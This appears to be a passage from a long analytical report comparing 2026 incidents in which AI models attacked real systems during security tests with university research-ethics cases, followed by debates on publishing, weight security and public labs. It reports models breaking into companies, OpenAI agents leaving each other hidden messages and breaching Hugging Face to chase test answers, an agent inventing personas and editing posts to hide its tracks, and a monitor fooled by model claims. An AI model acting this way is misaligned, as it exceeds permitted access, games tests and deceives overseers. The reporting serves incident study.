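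In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise, and reached several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was there for less than an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to enter the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the owner had no connection with the exercise.

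Anthropic found the fourth case in August, while assembling records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The July search had missed a set of tests with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also attacked real systems. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

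In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). But in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the behavior misaligned. Anthropic had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the outside systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away signs that its surroundings were real and had pursued its task recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

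The investigation also found that Anthropic had made a decision resembling the trade-offs critics of companies worry about. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for giving up when it cannot finish a task legitimately. The other version was trained without these exercises and was also penalised for asking users unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks dropping the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model worse behaved. At the time, it had little evidence that the exercises worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Still, it based the decision on what customers would likely prefer, and people outside the company bore some of the consequences.

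After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. Contractors must now commit to isolating their machines, checking the isolation before every test and monitoring each run as it happens. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

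### One contractor and three companies

Irregular ran the faulty tests for other customers too. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that it normally checks the names of its invented companies against real ones, but overlooked a little-known internet domain. Models from several customers then attacked that domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to recheck an exercise that has worked before.

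In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes this as the first known case of Google's AI doing so on its own. Google confirmed the incident on September 18. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that the intrusions did no damage, and that the three companies had been informed. In the headline of *Gemini hacted three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. That is fair only if Google knew for months, and the date it found out is not public. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January case.

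Google did not consider Gemini's behavior misaligned. Anthropic had taken a similar view of Claude in July but abandoned it after six weeks of experiments. Gemini stopped, which counts in its favor. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually kept attacking. A company's first judgment of its own model therefore deserves little weight until somebody has repeated the run.

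Meta disclosed its case on August 5. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access, which it used to break into another company. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter from the Delaware senator questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with weakened safeguards.

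The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the trouble to the supply chain for tests rather than to separate failures by four models. That is right about the open connections. Several companies hired the same specialist, Irregular, so one badly chosen name and one wrong setting exposed outsiders to all of their models. But this explanation leaves out what the models did once they were online, and two of the year's most serious cases did not involve Irregular.

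### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandboxes were also supposed to have no internet access, but in this case the models got around the controls. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the chronology.

In late May a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software service and sometimes reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about the same activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair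 did not understand what the messages had been for.

By July 8 the agents had restored their message board and their route to the internet. Over the next few days they entered Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's alarms did not prompt an investigation until July 19, and the next day the company connected what it was investigating to the Hugging Face intrusion. It informed Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

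Thea Ekins-Coward's equipment in Hawaii also gave a small warning before the explosion in which she lost an arm, and work continued there too. OpenAI had more evidence of a problem than she did, with an alert, an outage and colleagues who had seen the agents' messages. A company's chain of command is supposed to make it safer, but it helps only if staff recognise what is worth reporting, and at OpenAI what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July.

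The agents were looking for answers to test questions. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the set, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed came from those 198. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read online that the scoring would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not, so the intrusion into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

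OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, delayed some of its largest training runs and called the incident a "warning shot". Another unreleased model also escaped that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before its announcement, OpenAI had described pausing this other model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

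### A government test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because real attackers have it, and had switched off the developers' filters.

Between July 25 and 28, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

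AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI told GitHub about the incident before announcing it on August 4. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided. Its staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

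Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the company's own four incidents. That statement does not cover this incident, in which an agent running on the model involved in Anthropic's most serious incident altered what it had posted.

### Two university experiments

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed changes, or patches, to the volunteers who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The AISI agent attempted something similar six years later. Wu and Lu wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could get a security hole past the reviewers. By their account, they warned the reviewers before anyone could adopt the code, and none of the deliberately flawed patches reached the finished system.

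Wu and Lu had not asked the university's ethics board beforehand because they did not consider the work research on people. When they did ask, the board agreed and issued an exemption. The Linux maintainers, who had spent unpaid hours reviewing patches written to deceive them, disagreed. In April 2021 a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the whole university after another student in the group sent in patches that looked suspicious. The computer science department suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper. Linux developers then had to recheck more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions, most of which proved sound.

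From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted the comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a counsellor for abuse victims. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. They reported that readers credited these comments with changing their minds at several times the rate for human commenters.

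The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not consented to an experiment. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26, 2025. The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university said the committee had warned that the project would be exceptionally challenging. The committee had also given the team non-binding advice to justify its method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

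Minnesota's board failed because it did not regard the deceived volunteers as research subjects. Zurich's board recognized the problem but failed because it could not make the researchers address it.

### The cases side by side

| Laboratory | Event | How it came to light | Disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models attacked real systems in four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic searched its records in July and August, after OpenAI's announcement | Affected organisations from July 27; public on July 30 and in September | Pause in tests, stricter rules for contractors, METR investigation |
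| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 | Unclear | Companies on an unknown date; public on September 18 | Changes to test procedures |
| Meta | A model entered one company's system | Unclear | Public on August 5 | A senator's questions; Meta promised a retrospective |
| OpenAI | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 | Hugging Face and public on July 21 | Main model isolated, training runs delayed, outside investigation |
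| AISI (UK government) | Agents targeted real people and a software project in July 2026 | Security monitoring, within three days | Government on July 28; public on August 4 | Tests ended, new controls on internet access |
| University of Zurich | Researchers posted covert AI comments, November 2024 to March 2025 | Researchers told the moderators | Users on April 26, 2025 | Warning to the principal investigator, no publication |
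| University of Minnesota | Researchers sent flawed patches to Linux in August 2020 | Their own paper | Public in late 2020 | Ban on the university's contributions, paper withdrawn |

Comparing the rows directly would make universities look safer than the evidence justifies. Academic groups seldom test unreleased models with the filters off, so they had far fewer chances to cause the kind of incident the companies had. Disclosure was also largely voluntary, so the table lists institutions that looked for incidents, found something and disclosed it, or whose victims noticed. A university group whose agent got onto the internet without authorization last spring may have no records to search.

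Outsiders could impose consequences on the universities, while the companies mostly chose their own remedies. The Linux maintainers could bar the University of Minnesota from contributing, and Reddit's moderators could file a complaint that the researchers' university had to answer. Some of the companies' remedies were expensive, and Anthropic halted all cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review, a faster response than any by UCLA or Texas Tech. But the businesses that the models broke into had no comparable power over Anthropic, Google or Meta.

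### Rates that differ by a factor of thousands

Two laboratories published how many tests they had run, so a nominal rate of problems can be calculated for each. In its July review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found problems in six, or about one in 23,500. AISI found problems in 10 of 122, or one in 12. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, although Mythos 5 was involved in both.

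AISI cannot have been 2,000 times more careless than Anthropic, because their runs were not comparable. All of AISI's agents had internet access and were working on one very hard exercise, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible within its intended limits. Anthropic's denominator covers many exercises, and in most of them the model may have had no open internet connection or no reason to use one. A useful denominator would include only runs in which the model could get out and was stuck on its task. Otherwise, searching more records can make the rate look better even though nothing that happened has changed. Dividing the seven runs in all four of Anthropic's incidents by the 481 million records in its wider search lowers the rate to one in 69 million.

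Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer, because they faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so one out-of-bounds run could lead to several more.

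Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but does not give the total number of simulations. Google and Meta gave no figure when they confirmed their cases. No total is available for universities, so their incident rate cannot be calculated.

### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect reports of AI going wrong, much as the Chemical Safety Board lists laboratory accidents. Their treatment of the Meta case shows that a count of entries means little. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from published reports, has one entry for the case, number 1649, based on three reports. The entry is dated August 5, 2026, when Meta confirmed the intrusion, not when it happened. A rise in entries for August would therefore partly reflect when companies chose to disclose incidents.

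The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. It has at least three entries for one event, in which a Meta AI model broke into another company's systems during testing. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to those systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the intrusion with an unrelated court order about children's mental health, which carried a $567 million penalty. A researcher who counted these entries would record three incidents instead of one and could wrongly link the penalty to the intrusion.

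Better editing would remove the duplicates but would not reveal unpublished cases. Until September 2026, even a perfect database of news reports would have omitted Google's May intrusions and Anthropic's January one. A database can also overcount. Irregular says its customers' later disclosures concern the same underlying fault that Anthropic announced in July and are "not materially separate incidents". One fault is the right count for someone studying contractors, but someone studying models needs to count every run in which a model attacked a real system, and the owners of those systems would reasonably count each intrusion.

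### Limits that existed only in words

At Texas Tech, the professors' limit on explosives was only verbal, and some students were never told about it. Anthropic's tests did not have even a verbal limit. The instructions told Claude, falsely, that it had no internet access, but did not forbid it to use the internet or list which systems it could attack. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet".

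AISI gave its agents no instruction against targeting real people, because it had not been clear with earlier models that one was needed. Zurich's committee did state its limit explicitly, but the researchers still broke the platform's rules.

A written limit would probably have been enough at Texas Tech. The evidence that written limits are enough for AI models is mixed. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 case and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But one of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the agents carried on. In such cases the useful precaution is a barrier that works whatever the model concludes, like the sealed connection that everyone thought Irregular's tests had.

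### A hazard that acts by itself

In early July, OpenAI closed the route its agents had used, and within days they had found new ones. Chemical safety has no close equivalent, because a reaction does not look for another way to overheat after engineers repair the cooling system. Pathogens are a closer comparison, since they multiply and spread without anyone's help, and a population of them can evolve resistance to a drug. But agents at both OpenAI and AISI also left instructions for other agents, which viruses do not do.

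A model's output can also undermine the systems meant to monitor it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, built on a Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated. With those claims removed, it flagged about half. This is a problem for any laboratory that relies on reading a model's reasoning, which is often the easiest way to find out what the model is trying to do.

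Unlike a leaking flask, an AI model can sometimes stop the harm it is causing. Anthropic's research model stopped its own attack, and developers can train models to stop more reliably. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is progress, but 30% is still a high failure rate, and Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply outside the simulation.

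The kind of discipline Norac imposed on its chemists would have prevented much of this. Someone could have tested the connection, checked the company name and stopped work at the first alert. The companies had the staff and money to do all three, but did them only after the damage. Once they knew, however, they could search millions of records and rebuild their systems within weeks, which few university groups could do. Universities have avoided the problem largely because they lacked models capable of causing it, and that protection may not last. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A doctoral student will then be able to run such a model on a university's machines, with no contractor to hold responsible and perhaps nobody reading the logs.

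## Publishing, withholding and guarding dangerous results

The incidents of 2026 ended when somebody stopped the runs, but stopping a run cannot contain a model or dangerous method that has left the laboratory, because other people then have it. Some critics fault academics for publishing things they should withhold, and others fault companies for not disclosing things the public needs to know.

### What copying changes

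Chemists guard a dangerous substance largely by limiting how much of it there is, as Texas Tech did after its explosion, and a storeroom manager can detect a loss by weighing the stock. Neither precaution works for model weights, because a thief can make any number of copies and leave the original in place. In a 2024 report on the subject that shaped much of the later discussion, the research institute RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they embody its spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

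Weights are not the only thing that can get out.

| What gets out | What the recipient still needs | What the custodian can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of a chemical | Nothing, until it runs out | Recover it |
| A published recipe for a chemical | Ingredients, equipment, skill | Ask the government to restrict the ingredients |
| Model weights | Computers to run the model | Almost nothing |
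| A method for training better models | Data, many chips, money | Almost nothing |
| A model's answers, in bulk | A model of their own to train on them | Close the accounts, though the recipient keeps what it learned |

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't require the weights, so even if a company guards them perfectly, customers who buy access to the model can copy some of its abilities.

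Defenses against distillation can also hinder honest researchers. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. While it applied, an academic testing a model could not have known whether a poor answer was the best the model could do.

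Nobody can take back a published result. A journal can retract a false paper, but retracting one that is true and dangerous would only draw attention to it. Authors also cannot always tell which results need guarding. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) gives the example of Arthur Galston, a botany student who published a thesis in 1943 on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange.

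### The habit of publishing

The argument that universities leak by design starts with their incentives. Academics win posts, grants and credit by publishing, so a professor gains almost nothing by withholding a finding. Students also need papers, and they leave within a few years, taking what they know with them. Visitors pass through research groups, and thousands of people connect their own devices to the university's network. A determined professor could still keep a secret, but with little help from the university.

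Journals provide a late and weak check. Holtcamp reports a survey of life-science journals in which only 12 of the 155 that answered had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, which describe research that people could use for harm as well as good. One editor had reviewed such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual-use". In 2005 the US health department asked a leading journal not to publish a paper on how terrorists might contaminate the milk supply. The journal published it, arguing that the public should know of the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer. AI researchers often bypass even this check by posting their papers online before an editor has seen them.

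The journal's argument was more than an excuse. Publication was how other chemists learned of the danger after Karen Wetterhahn's poisoning.

University AI groups also have few models worth stealing, but their findings can be dangerous. A group that finds a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards, or to hide deception from every known test, can describe it in a ten-page paper, and its members' careers depend on publishing it.

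Companies leak this kind of knowledge too, because their researchers change employers and talk to friends. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Universities probably still leak more, but any comparison should take companies' leaks into account.

### Bird flu and a drug company's warning

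By 2011 two university groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

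The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel created after the 2001 anthrax attacks, to review both papers. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended publishing them without the key details and sharing those only with researchers who needed them. The board had no legal power to enforce this (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals agreed anyway, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also paused such experiments, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year.

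Fouchier still wanted to publish in full. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he argued that scientists watching for outbreaks in affected countries needed to know which mutations to look for, and that terrorists had much easier ways to do harm. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting agreed with him. The board reversed itself in March, voting unanimously for publication of a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 for publication of the other.

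The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the board also reversed its position because redaction was unworkable. There was no good international mechanism for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that full publication was safe, because without redaction the board could only choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone.

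A company faced a similar choice a decade later. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, was invited to a conference held by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The organisers wanted to know how AI for finding medicines could be misused, which the company had never considered. Its researchers tried misusing their own software and found that it could propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, about as easily as medicines. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they stopped without narrowing down the results or testing any substance.

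In 2022 they published a commentary that announced the finding but withheld details of the method, though they had shown these to the journal's reviewers. The company's chief executive, Ekins, adds in his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. Control was imperfect, since the journal accidentally released the paper before telling its authors.

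The two cases differ in how much legitimate readers needed the sensitive details, so withholding them does not by itself show that the company was the more careful custodian. The company could warn people that such software could be misused without publishing its method. Fouchier's warning was about particular mutations, and outbreak watchers could not use it unless they knew which ones. The company also lost very little by omitting the details, because it had no product or scientific priority that depended on them. The omission probably protected the public less than it appears to, since similar open-source software is readily available, according to the commentary. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had shown how often something possible in theory fails in practice.

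The company's main advantage was timing, because people who understood weapons read its text before it went to a journal, whereas the biosecurity board received the flu papers only after the experiments were over. A university could copy this cheaply by asking for a security review when a project is proposed, as US policy began to require in 2012 for some government-funded work with dangerous pathogens.

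### What companies keep to themselves

Companies are more likely than universities to withhold their research. Chesterman and Loy warn that as frontier models become more proprietary, universities find it harder to examine them, reproduce results or dispute companies' claims.

*On closed-door AI safety research* considers why a company might withhold its safety findings. Being the only safe developer is a selling point, and publishing a safety method may help rivals make their models more useful. A company that publishes a remedy it finds too expensive to use may also be asked why it isn't using it. Similarly, people in the self-driving car industry told researchers that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

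The evidence about AI companies is mostly testimony. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad. Former OpenAI employee Calvin French-Owen wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on existential risk does get published. Steven Adler, who has left OpenAI, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. If that is typical, it is the most damaging of these practices, because outsiders could help with unsolved problems.

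According to the same article, innocent reasons may explain most unpublished work. Papers take time, small engineering improvements seldom seem worth writing up, and some findings, such as a working attack on a released model's safeguards, should stay private. Companies have also published things that embarrassed them, as they did with the incidents of 2026.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found that safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. On this measure companies are not neglecting safety, and other researchers cite their safety papers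 more than the universities'.

Company safety papers, however, are mostly about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while universities do most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-risk uses and effects of released products, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These made up only 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while the universities published 53 on each. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, the companies published 24 and the universities 28. Paying customers notice wrong answers quickly, so companies have more reason to study accuracy openly than any other product risk.

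The figures have limits. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by keywords and with an AI model that read only titles and abstracts. The universities they studied are among the richest in American computer science, they did not collect papers from Meta's own website, and the data stop well before the events of 2026. The most important limit for judging secrecy is that they could count only published work. A company that studied how persuasive its chatbot was and withheld the results would look the same in the data as one that never studied the question. The companies may therefore know a good deal more than they have published.

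### A restricted model and open ones

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company believed that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave the model to organisations that could repair the software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software are also mentioned. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

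Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but described its dangers at length. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the accompanying account of the model's abilities ran to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had similarly published a warning about its finding and kept the details private.

Anthropic has since widened access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company now offers the same underlying model as Fable, which anyone can buy but which has safeguards that limit it in risky areas, and as Mythos, which is for vetted security teams and biologists. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for misuse. It can set this condition because customers never receive the model's weights.

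The US government can also restrict access. The German broadcaster DW reports that on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including that of its own foreign employees. The government lifted the order about three weeks later. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Export controls gave Washington a power that the AI laws of California and New York lack, but the order restricted only who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training more. A similar order would probably disrupt a university laboratory more, because so many graduate students come from abroad.

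Other companies give their weights away. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most known Chinese frontier models are completely open. Releasing weights is a more drastic form of publication than almost anything a university does, because the reader gets the working model and not just a description. Anyone can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and CBS News describes the danger in the headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

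Open weights also help people who defend systems or study models. University groups depend on open-weight models for most of their experiments. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, helped contain the attack. The US was considering a ban on open-weight models at the time. Supporters of open weights had published an open letter by early August, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

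Konwinski makes the general case for openness: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He points to medicine and aviation, which became safer because outsiders could find mistakes. This argument is persuasive for design faults, which engineers can correct in the next version. It is less persuasive when the hazard is the model's skill at breaking into computers, because finding the problem doesn't bring back copies that have already been released.

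Restricting access to a model mainly delays the spread of its capabilities. If open-weight models reach the same level within a year or so, the lasting benefit of Project Glasswing will be the software its members repaired before then.

### How well companies guard their weights

A company that keeps its weights private still has to prevent their theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes the 2024 RAND report, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each could stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, SL3 organized cybercrime and disloyal insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of the most capable states. SL5 could plausibly stop those states even when stealing the model is a top priority for them.

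In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centers and model weights, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies don't publish their levels, so this is an informed guess. SL5 was still some way off when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

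METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that twelve companies' policies share measures to protect model weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* is sceptical of these plans, noting that only Anthropic had said it wanted to keep states out and doubting that it would manage this before AI began to speed up AI research dramatically.

The Mythos restriction then failed on its first day, against people far less capable than a state. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup,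 to guess where the model was. They reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

These people could use the model but did not obtain its weights, which Anthropic may guard much better. But restricting who may use a model depends on access controls, and two outside firms had weakened them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes two lapses by Anthropic in the previous month, when a misconfigured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview early and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Irregular's own record is a further warning, since it also ran the tests that left models connected to the internet.

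Universities would probably do worse. Even SL3 requires protection against disloyal insiders, which means vetting people and limiting what each person can access. Both would be difficult for a research group that takes in new students every year and encourages them to share their work. Universities have rarely needed such protection so far, because they have held few models that a government would want to steal.

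### What secrecy contains and what it conceals

Secrecy limits a hazard when the harm depends on somebody obtaining the information, but when the harm can happen anyway, secrecy hides the hazard from people who could otherwise protect themselves.

| Information | Who could do harm with it | Who could prevent harm with it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks | Anyone with the computers to run it | Defenders, through supervised access | Keep secret |
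| Methods that speed up AI research | Careless or hostile developers | Evaluators and regulators | Keep secret, but let evaluators see them |
| Unrepaired flaws in common software | Attackers | Whoever maintains the software | Tell the maintainers, publish after the repair |
| Mutations that help a virus spread | A skilled attacker | Scientists watching for outbreaks | Share with vetted scientists |
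| Failed tests, near misses and accidents | Hardly anyone, once specifics are removed | Customers, regulators, other laboratories | Publish |
| Ways to make models safer | Occasionally, a rival seeking better models | Every developer | Publish in most cases |

Some results are hard to classify as safe or dangerous to publish. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, to make AI follow human intentions. It also made chatbots possible, and their profits paid for more powerful models. Someone deciding in advance whether to publish it as a safety method could reasonably have decided for or against.

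The people who decide which results are too dangerous to publish usually have a stake in the decision. A company can withhold an embarrassing test result by calling it dangerous, while an academic can publish a dangerous method by calling it harmless. Evaluators who are allowed to read confidential material and publish their conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic, are a partial check on companies. University AI groups have no similar check, apart from occasional schemes like Stanford's review.

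Software flaws and viral mutations are the hardest results to handle, because some people need the information and nobody else should have it. Somebody must choose the recipients, check who they are and deliver the details. No agency would do this for the bird flu papers in 2012. Anthropic did it for Mythos Preview, but it chose the recipients itself, and outsiders gained access on the first day.

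## Public laboratories and shared custody

Governments can also act as custodians of dangerous research. Two government laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the last authorized stocks of smallpox virus, and several writers want governments to take a similar role with frontier AI models. A public laboratory would have no product to sell or shareholders to please. If it replaced the competing companies, it would also end the race between them.

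Three proposals differ in who would hold the model weights, who could stop the work and who would pay. Belfield noted in 2024 that nobody had systematically worked out the details of an international AI laboratory, so the table assumes it would copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

| | International laboratory | US-led allied project | Open research commons |
|---|---|---|---|
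| Problem it addresses | Costs too high for one country, and benefits that reach only a few | Competition between companies, and their weak security | A few companies deciding who may do frontier research |
| Who would hold the weights | The laboratory, on a shared computing cluster | The project, in data centers on US soil | Not settled |
| Who could stop work | Member states, by vote | The US government | Not settled |
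| Who would pay | Member states | The United States, its allies and companies | Governments, charities and companies |

### A CERN for AI

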